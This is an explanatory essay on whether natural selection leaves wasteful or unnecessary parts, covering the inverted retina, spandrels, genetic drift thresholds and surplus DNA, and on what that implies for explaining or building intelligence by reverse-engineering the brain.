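# Does natural selection leave unnecessary or inefficient parts, and what follows for reverse-engineering intelligence?

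## The argument from evolution to a simpler design for intelligence

Reverse-engineering means working out how an existing system does what it does, either to explain it or to build another with the same ability. Neuroscientists and engineers have long discussed doing this to the brain, and a shortcut often comes up. The argument is that brains evolved without a plan, through a long series of adjustments to whatever was already there, and only had to be good enough for survival and reproduction. On this view, the brain must contain a lot of waste, which anyone trying to explain or build intelligence can leave out.

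The first half of that argument is biology, most of it textbook material.

### How natural selection works

In natural selection, heritable traits become more common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. The geneticist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions it needs in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* discusses: individuals differ, the differences are inherited, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In Darwin's example, longer legs help wolves catch prey and avoid starving, long-legged wolves have long-legged pups, and over many generations long legs become the norm.

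Selection pressure comes from the overproduction of offspring. T. Ryan Gregory (2009) notes in *Understanding Natural Selection* that an oyster may release 114 million eggs in one spawn, yet oyster numbers stay roughly level, so on average only two of a pair's offspring reproduce. Any heritable difference that changes an offspring's odds of being one of those two can be selected for or against.

Fitness here means an organism's expected reproductive success relative to others in its population. A trait that makes life longer or easier has no evolutionary effect unless it also changes the number of offspring, and a trait that shortens life can spread if it increases that number.

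New variants come from mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, and from the reshuffling of existing variants in sexual reproduction. The chance that a mutation occurs does not depend on whether it would help. Most mutations make no difference to survival or reproduction, most of the others do harm, and a few help. PBS gives the example of two mouse populations, one with dark coats living on dark rock and the other with light coats living on light rock. The mutation behind the difference was random, but mice that matched their background left more young, so each population came to match its rock. People often wrongly suppose that the mice turned dark because they needed to.

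The simplest mathematical model of selection fits on one line. Take a gene with two variants, A and a, in an animal that carries two copies of each gene. Let p be the share of A among all the copies in the population and q the share of a. Let u, v and w be the fitness of animals with two copies of A, one copy and none. If the animals mate at random, the share of A in the next generation is

p′ = (u·p² + v·p·q) / (u·p² + 2v·p·q + w·q²)

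If each copy of A adds one per cent to fitness, then u = 1.02, v = 1.01 and w = 1. Even this slight advantage takes A from 1 per cent of the copies to about 1.01 per cent after one generation, and to 99 per cent after a little over 900. The formula has no term for economy, good workmanship or future usefulness. A wasteful part can change the outcome only by changing u, v or w, that is, by reducing the number of offspring the animal leaves.

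The formula also leaves out chance. Genetic drift is random change in how common a gene variant is, and it is strongest in small populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Genetic Drift* explains it with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws a large handful will get roughly the urn's mix of colours, but a small handful may look quite different. If each handful stocks the next urn, the mix changes randomly over the generations, and a colour can vanish or take over without having any advantage. Biologists disagree about how much of evolution works this way. Since the 1950s, they have argued over whether local advantage or chance explains why populations of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* differ in their mix of shells, which come in pink, brown and yellow with zero to five bands.

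Evolution has no plan. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, drift is random, and selection depends only on how well existing variants perform in the current environment. Gregory notes that the ideal form of a feature is irrelevant, and that no feature can spread because it might become useful later. Darwin wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker in 1857 that organic beings are "not perfect, only perfect enough to struggle with their competitors". A set of Stanford course notes, *Introduction to Neuroscience*, compares evolution to telephone companies, which keep running old twisted-pair lines because they can hardly cut off the customers who depend on them. Evolution likewise cannot scrap a working design and start again, because every intermediate animal has to survive and reproduce.

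### The argument in six steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection favours variants that raise reproductive success, whether or not they are efficient.
2. Evolution can only alter what already exists, by steps that can each spread.
3. So evolved systems contain inefficient or unnecessary parts.
4. The brain is an evolved system.
5. So some parts of the brain are unnecessary for intelligence.
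6. So a person who wants to explain or build intelligence can ignore those parts.

Steps 1 and 2 restate the biology above, and step 4 is not in dispute here. Biologists call the restriction in step 2 path dependence.

Step 3 has real support. One source of superfluous features is the by-product, or spandrel, a term Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took from architecture for a feature that exists as a side effect of another trait, not because selection favoured it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989) gave a more general reason in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*. Many AI programs of the time split a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, with no superfluous parts. Following a remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Dennett thought such programs too economical to resemble a mind. A designer who leaves no slack has to know in advance which problems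 the system will meet. Natural selection involves no such knowledge, and time is far scarcer than material in nature, so Dennett expected evolved designs to contain a great many elements, only some of which do anything significant.

Step 3 also doesn't follow from natural selection being an inefficient search. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* fairly describes that search as slower and less efficient than a human brain, but a slow and wasteful search can still produce an economical design if it runs long enough, and nervous systems have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

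Jonathan Page (2026) makes steps 5 and 6 of the argument in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*. Page argues that the brain's machinery is the product of one particular evolutionary history, constrained by biochemistry and by our ancestors' environments, and that much of what the brain does is therefore "incidental to the computations it performs". Page concludes that builders of machine intelligence should copy biology's computations but not its machinery. The paper proposes six such computations, including one that selects the inputs that matter and one that tracks where the system is. One criterion for the list is that a computation must recur in lineages that evolved independently. For example, amoebae follow chemical gradients and bees choose visual targets. Page interprets both as selecting inputs, by means that have almost nothing in common, which suggests that the problem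 itself requires selection.

Page uses "incidental" to mean that other machinery could perform the same computation, not that the brain could do without the machinery it has. Page offers no evidence that any part of the brain is waste. The six computations are a working hypothesis, and Page concedes that evidence from organisms alone cannot show that machines must perform them too.

### Explaining a brain and building a machine

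In February 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering put reverse-engineering the brain on a list of 14 grand challenges. *Reverse-engineer the brain* (Dharmendra Modha, 2008) reproduces a description of the challenge that mentions both thinking machines and advances in health care, but these goals require different knowledge. A neurologist who hopes to treat epilepsy has to know what the patient's brain contains, including anything a better design would lack, while a company that wants software to transcribe speech doesn't need to know this.

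In *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski uses software engineering to distinguish reverse engineering from re-engineering. Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross defined reverse engineering in 1990 as analysing a system into its components and their relations and then representing it at a higher level of abstraction. Re-engineering goes further and produces the system again in a new form. Miłkowski's example is the IBM 709 and its successor, the 7090, which ran the same programs and gave the same outputs. They differed in speed and broke down in different ways because the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors. The tubes don't matter to someone who only wants to run the programs, but they may fully explain why the 709 failed on a given afternoon.

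Miłkowski takes a second distinction from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A simulation is weakly equivalent to the original if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also produces them by the same causal process. Miłkowski holds that only strong equivalence explains anything about the original, and that a weakly equivalent machine proves only that the same outputs can be produced another way.

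This splits step 6 in two, one part about building intelligence and the other about explaining it. A builder needs weak equivalence at most. If the machine works, it doesn't matter whether the brain part it lacks was wasteful, efficient or indispensable. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes most AI engineers as working this way, aiming at human performance on a task without reference to how people do it. The evolutionary premises matter little to them, except as encouragement that the job may be smaller than the brain's complexity suggests if much of the brain is unnecessary. A theorist explaining how the brain produces an ability may leave out only the parts that make no difference to that ability. A clumsy part that the brain uses belongs in the explanation, even if an engineer could easily improve on it.

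Some doubt that the brain can be explained by the usual method of dividing it on paper into components and assigning each a role. Schierwagen (2012), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that biological and engineered systems differ fundamentally and that projects to reverse-engineer the brain overlook this. Miłkowski finds the argument weak. He objects that Schierwagen generalises from some poorly conceived attempts to simulate a column of cortex to the failure of all reverse-engineering. He also objects that Schierwagen assumes that anyone who decomposes a system must find the abilities of the whole in its separate parts, which the main advocates of decomposition explicitly deny. This reply seems right, but it shows only that the method is not hopeless, and the brain's parts may still lack clear roles.

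### Carroll's opposite lesson

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Designs, Intelligent and Stupid* (2007), a short piece for *Discover* magazine, started from the same biology but reached a different conclusion. Carroll first argued against the idea that a designer made living things, citing their poor workmanship, including spandrels. The key point was that evolution tries out small variations on genomes rather than on bodies, and a useful feature will evolve only if some small genetic change leads towards it and is already useful when it occurs.

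Eyes can evolve gradually because even a few light-sensitive cells on the skin would help a sightless animal. A partly formed wheel, however, would be useless. Carroll remarked that a snake on wheels might be very efficient, but that ordinary evolution has no way to produce one.

Carroll concluded that brain-like behaviour would be hard to reproduce, not that engineers, who can build wheels, can also build simpler minds. The brain may well be a computer, but it arose without top-down planning, and such "organic design" produces structures very unlike the ones programmers write. Processing spreads across the whole brain and distant pieces interact, so there are no tidy subprograms to find and copy.

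Carroll offered as evidence that computers were better than people at multiplication but still poor poets. That was reasonable in 2007 but is now out of date. The programs that learned to write verse were large trained networks with no neat subprograms, which fits Carroll's picture of a mind-like system. But their makers did not copy the brain, so the difficulty of untangling an organic design turned out to be less of an obstacle to building such programs than Carroll implied.

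Just after predicting an abundance of non-functional elements, Dennett makes the cautious reading more precise with an example from trained neural networks. Some internal units respond to categories people recognise, such as dogs or cats, while others look like noise. The evolutionary argument implies that the noisy units are clutter. Yet if one disables the dog unit, the network still recognises dogs almost as well as before, and if one disables the noisy units and keeps the interpretable ones, the network stops working. Dennett gives no figures and has small artificial networks in mind, so the example is not a measurement of brains, but it does show that failing to identify a part's role does not establish that it has none.

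### Where the argument looks weakest

Step 3 is the first doubtful one. Steps 1 and 2 allow waste but do not guarantee any particular amount of it. An animal that needs less food to maintain its tissue may raise more young, so efficiency can affect fitness even though selection does not favour it for its own sake. How much waste survives depends on how much food it uses, how strong drift is in that population, and whether any series of small changes leads to the more efficient design.

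Step 5 has two problems. A general claim that evolved systems contain unnecessary parts does not show that the brain has any, let alone the parts of it that produce thought. The meaning of "unnecessary" also shifts, from wasteful to not needed for intelligence. The brain tissue that keeps an animal breathing is in one sense unnecessary for intelligence, however efficient it is, while a feature that began as a useless by-product may now be essential to the animal's thinking. Evolutionary waste is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for step 5 to be true.

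Step 6 seems weakest when the aim is explanation, because it requires a way to tell which parts to ignore, and step 5 doesn't provide one. *The hardware is the software* (2023) poses the same problem as an open question for neuroscientists: which principles of biological intelligence would hold whatever the underlying physics, and which belong only to life on Earth? An engineer can often get by without the answer by trying designs and keeping the ones that work, but a theorist of the brain has to work it out for each part.

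## What "unnecessary" and "inefficient" mean

Step 3 of the argument is that evolved systems contain inefficient or unnecessary parts. We can't check that claim without knowing what the parts are unnecessary for and what they are inefficient compared with.

### Three senses of "necessary"

A part is needed in the organism if losing it harms the organism. It is needed for a particular function if losing it impairs that function. It is needed in any design if no system could perform the function without it.

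Poultry keepers often clip a hen's flight feathers so she can't fly over the fence. In a safe yard, she still eats, lays and lives much as before. The feathers were necessary for flight but, in that yard, not necessary in the organism. A wild bird with clipped wings would probably soon starve or be eaten, so whether a part is necessary in the first sense depends on where the animal lives. Feathers aren't necessary for flight in the third sense, since bats fly with wings of skin and airliners with wings of aluminium. Every heavier-than-air flyer does need some way to push air or exhaust gas downwards, but many different parts can do that job.

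A surgeon can take one kidney from a healthy donor, and the other grows and makes up much of the difference. Taking both would kill the donor unless a dialysis machine cleaned the blood instead. So without dialysis, the body needs at least one kidney, but neither one in particular. Dialysis also shows that a system can clean blood without a kidney. A researcher who tested for harm by removing one part at a time would wrongly conclude that kidneys do nothing, because they are redundant (two like parts do the same job).

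The appendix is the usual example of a useless organ because people digest food and live normal lives without it. But it contains immune tissue and may serve some immune function. In *The "Machinery" of Biocomplexity*, a speculative model of non-optimal designs in biology, Alicea (2011) suggests that it may be a working component of lesser importance. Good recovery after its removal doesn't prove that the loss is harmless, since selection can act on differences in reproductive success too small for surgical follow-up to detect.

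### Three standards of efficiency

One way to judge efficiency is against a physical limit. An eye cannot register more light than enters it, and a muscle cannot do more work than its fuel provides.

Another is the best design available under the animal's trade-offs, given its size, materials, food and everything else its body has to do. Thicker leg bones break less often but take more energy to swing, so the best leg is not the strongest one. "Available" can mean available to an engineer who starts afresh with the same materials, or reachable by small steps from the animal's ancestors. The laryngeal nerve, which runs from the brain down into the chest and back up to the throat, looks poor in the first sense but may be unavoidable in the second. This report uses the first sense, because calling a part badly designed usually implies it.

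The last standard is a human purpose. A beef cow gives enough milk for her calf, but a dairy farmer would rightly call her a poor dairy cow. The cow has still not failed at anything selection favoured in her ancestors.

### The retina

The retina is the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. In vertebrates, its light receptors, the rods and cones, point away from the light and sit behind the nerve cells that process their signals. Yong (2009), in *Living optic fibres bypass the retina's incompetent design*, calls this a major structural flaw and the last thing a designer would come up with. This arrangement also creates the blind spot, because the fibres that carry signals to the brain run across the front of the retina and there are no receptors where they pass back through it.

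The octopus eye has a lens and a retina like ours, but its receptors face the light instead of away from it. The two eyes evolved separately. According to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, the last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no image-forming eye.

Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, explain the vertebrate arrangement entirely by history. In early ancestors the receptors lay on the outer surface of a flat sheet of nerve tissue, facing outwards. When that sheet folded into a tube, which became the brain and spinal cord, the receptors ended up pointing into the tube. This did little harm, because the animals were almost transparent and used light mainly to tell day from night. Later, turning the receptors round would have wrecked the rest of the eye's development, so selection favoured keeping the layers in front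 of them transparent. Biologists have proposed many benefits of the inversion, such as filtering light or protecting the receptors, but Cisek and Hayden hold that it is not adaptive.

This arrangement loses some light to scattering. Earlier measurements found that the retina scatters 1 to 5 per cent of incoming light back out, and Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, estimate the total scattering at twice that or more. They wanted to know why so little light scatters, given that it crosses several layers of irregular cells. They suspected that the Müller cells were the reason. These cells are thin columns that span the full thickness of the retina, about 150 micrometres (0.15 millimetres), and biologists already knew that they support the neurons.

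The team opened fresh guinea pig eyes, removed the receptors and shone a green laser in from the front. The light formed a fairly regular pattern of bright spots where the receptors had been. When they measured reflected light instead, they saw dark tubes two to three micrometres wide running through the retina, which they identified with dyes as Müller cells.

An optical fibre keeps light inside because its core has a higher refractive index than its surroundings, meaning that light travels more slowly in it. For a very thin fibre, engineers calculate

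V = (πd/λ) · √(n₁² − n₂²)

where d is the fibre's diameter, λ the wavelength of the light, and n₁ and n₂ the refractive indices of the fibre and its surroundings. The higher V is, the better the fibre guides light. The main shaft of a Müller cell has an index of about 1.38, against about 1.36 for nearby neurons. Franze and colleagues calculated a V of 2.6 to 2.9 for deep red light and 3.6 to 4.0 for blue-green light, which is enough for guiding with little loss. They then used laser beams to hold single living cells between the ends of two optical fibres. With the fibres deliberately misaligned, a cell in the gap increased the light that got across by up to nine times.

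Other features reduce the damage. The fovea, the small central area that primates use for sharp vision, has no layers in front of its receptors. Subramanian and colleagues (2019) found that the nuclei of mouse rods reorganise as the retina matures, which reduces the light they scatter. Many nocturnal animals have a reflector behind the retina that sends light back through the receptors and makes the animals' eyes shine in headlights. The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) reports that vertebrate lineages appear to have evolved such reflectors dozens of times, and argues that they compensate for the inversion. That inference is weak, since a reflector would help in the dark whichever way the receptors faced.

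None of this shows that a retina works better with its nerve layers in front of the receptors. Later optical modelling suggests that Müller cells concentrate green and red light on the cones and let much of the blue leak to the rods, which greatly helps day vision and harms night vision little. But that benefit is relative to light crossing the same layers unguided, not to a retina with its receptors in front. The Müller cells may simply compensate for a poor arrangement.

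A more direct argument for the inversion is that it saves space. An eye with a lens needs a clear gap between the lens and the receptors to focus, and the nerve layers can sit in that gap. The eye would have to be bigger if those layers were behind the receptors. Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009), in *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*, conclude that the inverted retina saves space better, especially in small eyes. A layer 0.15 millimetres thick would take up 15 per cent of the length of a one-millimetre eye, but less than 1 per cent of a human eye, which is about 24 millimetres long. The argument is therefore much stronger for animals with tiny eyes, such as young fish, than for people.

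The octopus is also a poorer comparison than it seems. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* describes a retina made up mainly of receptors, each of which sends its own fibre to large optic lobes that do the processing. The vertebrate retina processes the image before sending it on. To find out whether inversion is a mistake, we would have to compare the vertebrate retina with one that did the same processing behind its receptors, which the octopus retina doesn't do.

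Baden and Nilsson, neurobiologists who study the evolution of vision, argue that the inverted design has many benefits that evolution might never have exploited if the eye had started the other way round. This fits much of what Cisek and Hayden say, since a layout can arise by historical accident and still turn out useful. But it contradicts their claim that nothing about the inversion is adaptive, and the space saving also counts against that claim.

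Biologists have not settled how the vertebrate retina became inverted. Lamb (2009), in *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception*, looks for clues to the infolding in the chemistry of vertebrate light-sensitive pigment, which light cannot reset after use, and in the dimness of the deep ocean. Oomens (2024), in *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, proposes instead that a light-sensitive patch bulged outwards into a transparent ball. Light entering the front would strike the receptors on the far side from behind, and these receptors would become an inverted retina once an opaque layer covered the outside of the ball.

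The retina is inefficient by the physical standard, though the measured loss outside the fovea is small. By the trade-off standard, its inverted layout is probably better for small eyes, and the question is undecided for large ones. Whether the layout is inefficient for a human purpose depends on the purpose. Many digital camera sensors once had their wiring in front of the light-sensitive elements because they were easier to make that way, and manufacturers who wanted better pictures in dim light moved the wiring behind. A camera maker would have good reason not to copy the retina's layout, even if it works well in a fish.

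### Gould and Lewontin on adaptive stories

The dispute over the retina depends partly on whether a part's current benefit explains why the part exists. Gould and Lewontin famously attacked evolutionary biology over this question in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979).

Gould and Lewontin began with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on four round arches. They used the word "spandrel" for the tapering triangular space left wherever two arches meet at right angles. Each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water into the narrowing corner. Gould and Lewontin argued that a dome on round arches has to leave such spaces, and that the artists used them so well that a visitor might think the architect had shaped the building around the mosaics.

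Gould and Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, or the Panglossian paradigm, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Biologists who follow it divide an organism into separate traits and explain each as the best design for some function. If a trait looks poorly designed, they call it a compromise that makes the whole organism as good as possible. Gould and Lewontin objected that this leaves no room for poor design with any other cause. The objection applies directly to the standard of trade-offs, because anyone who can invent a new trade-off whenever a part looks bad will never find an inefficient part.

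The central complaint was that "plausible stories can always be told", and that biologists too often accepted a story just because it was consistent with natural selection. One example was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. While the males of two pairs were out foraging, Barash placed a stuffed male near each nest, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model, and to a lesser extent their own mates, and were most aggressive the first time. Barash concluded that males guard against being cuckolded while it can still happen. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the model was a dummy, and that showing it for the first time after laying would have tested this. Other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found no such guarding. They suggested that mates were scarcer in that species, and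 called both results consistent with evolutionary theory.

Gould and Lewontin listed five alternatives to the idea that selection shaped a trait for its present use:

- Chance may have fixed the trait through genetic drift.
- The trait may be a side effect of selection on something else. In mice, selecting for body size alone also changes brain size.
- Selection and good design may come apart. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if the extra young all starve, and corals take shapes that suit the current because the current moulds them as they grow.
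- Several solutions may be equally good, with history deciding between them. On windy coasts, the land snail *Cerion* evolves white, thick, squat shells by any of 12 combinations of growth changes.
- The trait may have existed for other reasons and found a use later. Even if blushing turned out to attract mates, that would not explain why blood is red.

Gould later stressed, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, that the paper did not deny natural selection, only that it is responsible for everything about the form of organisms.

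Dennett replied in a 1983 article and at greater length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). One of his objections was that a dome can stand on four arches without spandrels like those of St Mark's, for example with small arches built across the corners. He argued that the builders chose smooth curved triangles because they wanted surfaces for mosaics, which would mean the spandrels were designed for a purpose.

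He also defended asking what a part is for, which is how biologists reverse-engineer an organism. In his view, the assumption of good design is useful even when it is wrong, because the error shows where to look for a constraint. If one explanation fails, trying another is ordinary science. He blamed lazy storytelling on particular biologists rather than the method itself.

Dennett seems right about the building, but blood would still be red for reasons unrelated to blushing. His defence of the method works only when someone tests the stories. Gould and Lewontin retell Francis Galton's anecdote about the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who decided that the ridges on fingertips must protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, and built an elaborate theory on it. Galton replied that the openings run along the tops of the ridges. Spencer had asked a good question, but looking at a finger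 showed that his answer was wrong. Franze and colleagues tested whether Müller cells guide light and confirmed it by measuring single cells, though this shows what the cells do now, not why they first evolved.

### Telling apart parts that seem useless

Vestigial structures are reduced remnants of parts that did more in an ancestor, but they can still be useful. In modern fish, the pineal gland is a light-sensitive organ on top of the head. In mammals it lies deep in the brain and can no longer detect light directly, but it still releases hormones according to the time of day, using signals from the eyes. In 2026 a team including Baden and Nilsson proposed that the pineal gland and the retina both descend from a single eye on top of the head of an ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. Zimmer (2026), reporting the proposal in *The New York Times*, quotes an outside biologist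 who finds it compelling but says "the jury is still out". If the proposal is right, the mammalian pineal gland is both a remnant of an eye and a working part of the body clock.

A by-product never had a function of its own. Gould and Lewontin describe a V-shaped pattern that recurs in the shells of many molluscs, as ridges, grooves or colours. In many clams the colours are hidden because the animal lives buried or an opaque skin covers its shell. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher therefore thought the pattern resulted from how shells grow. As further evidence, he noted that it varies a lot in most species but much less in the few where it has a use, such as one whose stripes camouflage it. Selection on a trait usually removes variants that work badly, so biologists can use variability to test for by-products.

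Spare capacity can look unnecessary because it is rarely used. A structure's safety factor is the load that breaks it divided by the largest load it normally carries. For the leg bones of running animals, it is often between two and four. Suppose thicker bone reduces an animal's expected offspring by 0.5 per cent, because the animal needs more food and runs more slowly, but cuts its lifetime risk of a fatal break from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If a fatal break halves an animal's offspring on average, the two effects cancel out. If breaks tend to happen earlier in life, they prevent more offspring, so the thicker bone is worth having even though most animals will never need it.

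Some parts have no known use and may have none, such as the noisy units in Dennett's neural networks. Nobody had shown that single Müller cells guide light until 2007, and a list of parts that vision could do without might well have included them before then.

### What this does to step 3

If "inefficient" means short of a physical limit, step 3 is trivially true. Every eye wastes some light, but so does every camera, so we can't conclude anything about evolution from that waste. If "inefficient" means poorly suited to a human purpose, step 3 is often true, but more because of the purpose than the animal.

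Step 3 is a substantial claim if it means that a part is worse than the best design available under the animal's trade-offs. If the available designs include those of an engineer free to start afresh, the claim is true of the laryngeal nerve and may be true of the human retina. It is false as a general law about evolved parts. The small eye shows the risk of judging by appearances, because its layout looks like an obvious blunder but probably works better there than the alternative.

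"Unnecessary" also has more than one sense. Some parts, such as the hidden colours of clams, are not needed by the organism at all, though it may be impossible to remove them alone. An animal could do without the redness of its blood but not without the haemoglobin that makes it red. Other parts are not needed for one particular function. This is easy to show, but it is weak evidence that the organism doesn't need the part, since a hen doesn't need flight feathers to lay eggs.

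For someone building a machine, the sense of "unnecessary" that matters most is that some other design could do the same job without the part. Nearly every part of every animal is unnecessary in this sense. Feathers, for example, would be unnecessary for flight even if they were perfect, because airliners fly without them.

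## What selection can and cannot remove

Natural selection favours reproductive success, not efficiency. It can still remove waste, because food used to maintain a useless part can't go into raising young. How much waste it removes depends on how much the waste reduces reproductive success compared with the strength of genetic drift.

Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, review what cells pay for their parts. They write the fitness of a cell that has gained a new feature as

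fitness = 1 − C + B

where 1 is the fitness of the cell without the feature, C is the feature's cost as a fraction of the cell's energy budget, and B is whatever the feature adds to survival and reproduction. For a useless feature B is zero, and the cell is worse off by C. This cost can be large. Many single-celled organisms swim with whip-like threads called flagella, which in most species take between 0.1 and 40 per cent of the budget to build. A cell that no longer needed to swim could gain a good deal by losing them.

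### The drift threshold

In an infinitely large population, selection would eventually remove any variant that reduces fitness, however slightly. Real populations are finite, so chance also affects which variants persist, an effect called drift. Biologists measure the strength of drift with the effective population size, N_e, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. N_e is usually far smaller than the actual population. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (Palazzo and Kejiou, 2022) gives a value of about 10,000 for humans, although there are more than eight billion of us.

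The selection coefficient, s, is the fraction by which a gene variant raises or lowers fitness. *Evolution as Explanation* (Kim, 2022), which urges neuroscientists to consider drift as well as selection when they explain neural codes, compares the strength of the two forces. The strength of drift is about 1/N_e, where N_e is the effective population size, so the ratio of selection to drift is about N_e·s. Selection mostly determines what happens to a variant when this ratio is well above 1, and chance does when it is well below 1.

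It is possible to be more exact. Suppose that a mutation changes one copy of a gene in an idealised population of N_e animals, and that each copy of the new version lowers fitness by s, so that an animal with two copies loses 2s. There are 2N_e copies of the gene in all. If the mutation made no difference, each copy would be equally likely to become the ancestor of every copy in some distant generation, so the new version's chance of taking over would be 1/(2N_e). With a small cost, the chance is approximately 2s/(eˣ − 1), where x = 4N_e·s. Dividing the second chance by the first gives

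chance compared with a neutral mutation = x/(eˣ − 1)

For N_e = 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Fitness cost of each copy | x | Chance of spreading to the whole population, compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | practically none |
| 0.01% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 0.005% | 2 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 81% |

A neutral mutation has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading through this whole population. But it can arise in any of 20,000 copies of the gene, so the two numbers cancel out, and neutral changes accumulate as fast as mutation produces them in a single copy. Changes that reduce fitness by 0.001 per cent accumulate 81 per cent as fast, so many slightly wasteful changes can build up over millions of generations. In a population of a million, however, x for a mutation with the same effect on fitness would be 40, and it would have practically no chance of spreading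 through the whole population.

Authors differ on the exact threshold. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, put it at 1/N_e for organisms with one copy of each gene and at half that for organisms with two, while Palazzo and Kejiou use 1/N_e for both. Some authors also define s as the disadvantage from two copies rather than from one, which turns the 4 in the formula into a 2. These differences matter little for rough estimates, because the chance of spreading falls gradually as x rises, from 58 per cent of the neutral chance at x = 1 to 7.5 per cent at x = 4.

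### Surplus DNA

The clearest examples of waste that selection fails to remove are in DNA, because a little extra DNA uses almost none of a cell's energy. Lynch and colleagues estimate that adding one base pair (one "letter" of DNA) uses about 100 molecules of ATP, the main carrier of energy in cells. Building a whole cell the size of the gut bacterium *E. coli* takes about 10 billion. One useless base pair therefore lowers the bacterium's fitness by about one part in 100 million. The effective population size (N_e) of such bacteria is also about 100 million, so selection is just strong enough to act on a single surplus base pair.

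A yeast cell is about 100 times larger, so the same base pair uses only one part in 10 billion of its energy. Cells in multicellular species are often ten times larger again, and these species also have far smaller populations. With an N_e of a million, which is large for a multicellular species, Lynch and colleagues calculate that an insertion must be more than 10,000 base pairs long for selection to remove it because of the energy it uses. Their own figure for the energy used per base pair implies a minimum length of 25,000 to 100,000 base pairs, depending on the threshold used. For a species with an N_e of 10,000, the insertion would have to be a hundred times longer.

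This is why large genomes can carry non-functional DNA. Genomes are roughly a thousand times larger in multicellular species than in bacteria, and most of the extra DNA doesn't code for proteins. About 98 per cent of the human genome is non-coding.

Biologists dispute how much of the human genome does anything. In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the genome's biochemical activity, concluded that at least 80 per cent of it had some function. Part of its evidence was that cells copy most of their DNA into RNA at some low level. Palazzo and Kejiou reply that we should expect this even if the genome is full of junk, since the molecules that copy DNA into RNA are imprecise and sometimes start in the wrong place. Many of the resulting RNAs are present at less than one copy per thousand cells. They prefer to measure how much of the genome is under selection. Harmful mutations rarely spread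 in DNA that matters, so it evolves more slowly than DNA that doesn't. By this test, less than 10 per cent of the human genome is functional.

That test may miss some useful DNA. A stretch could serve as a spacer, for example, even if its exact sequence made no difference. Non-coding DNA also includes many parts that cells need, such as the switches that turn genes on and off. But Palazzo and Kejiou seem right that finding a use for one piece of non-coding DNA is little evidence that the rest is useful.

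If drift explains the surplus, species with smaller effective population sizes (N_e) should carry more of it. *GTDrift* (Bénitière, Duret and Necsulea, 2024) cites a study of crustaceans in which species with a low N_e had larger genomes than their closest relatives. The same team had earlier used the idea to test alternative splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the RNA copy of a gene in different ways to get several products. If this variety is useful, as biologists often assume, species in which selection works well should have more of it, but they should have less if most of it is error. The team concluded that most alternative splicing has no function.

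In some species, selection can also fail to remove extra copies of whole genes. Copying a typical yeast gene and making RNA and protein from the copy uses about one part in 21,000 of the cell's energy budget. Schavemaker and Lynch report that this is enough for selection to act against any gene duplication in yeast, and that the same is true of *E. coli*. But in the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the small plant *Arabidopsis*, many genes can duplicate without selection acting against them.

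Drift may also let many small inefficiencies add up to a large one. Lynch and colleagues collected maximum growth rates for 934 species, from bacteria to fish larvae. The fastest bacteria grow about as fast as ribosomes, the machines that make a cell's proteins, physically allow. Among organisms that have cell nuclei and feed on others, the maximum rate falls about a hundredfold from the smallest to the largest. Standard explanations, such as the difficulty of supplying nutrients to a large body, predict a steeper fall. Lynch and colleagues suggest that larger organisms have smaller effective populations and so accumulate more mutations that each slow growth slightly.

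The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't yet predict how steeply growth should fall with size. Lynch and colleagues themselves point out another difficulty. If each mutation harmed growth exactly as much as it harmed fitness, the smallest species would need about five million slightly harmful changes, at about half of all the sites in their genomes, to account for the drop in growth that goes with a tenfold increase in size. The explanation works better if some mutations slow growth noticeably while barely affecting fitness.

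### How much useless tissue could a brain hide?

Surplus DNA survives because it takes little energy to maintain, whereas brain tissue takes a lot. An adult human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's resting energy. Suppose that each copy of some mutation adds a useless structure that takes a fraction f of the brain's energy, and that fitness falls by the fraction of the body's energy that the structure uses, as in Schavemaker and Lynch's equation for cells. Then s = 0.2f. Selection begins to matter at about x = 1, which for an N_e of 10,000 means that s is 1/40,000 and f is 1/8,000.

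So selection could act against a wholly useless structure that used more than roughly 1/8,000 of the brain's energy. At the brain's average rate of energy use, a structure at that threshold would weigh about a sixth of a gram, close to the weight of the pineal gland. Selection would still be weak at that size. For a structure ten times as large, weighing less than two grams, x is 10 and the mutation has only about 1/2,200 of the neutral chance of spreading. Taking 1/N_e as the threshold instead raises the bound to 1/2,000 of the brain's energy.

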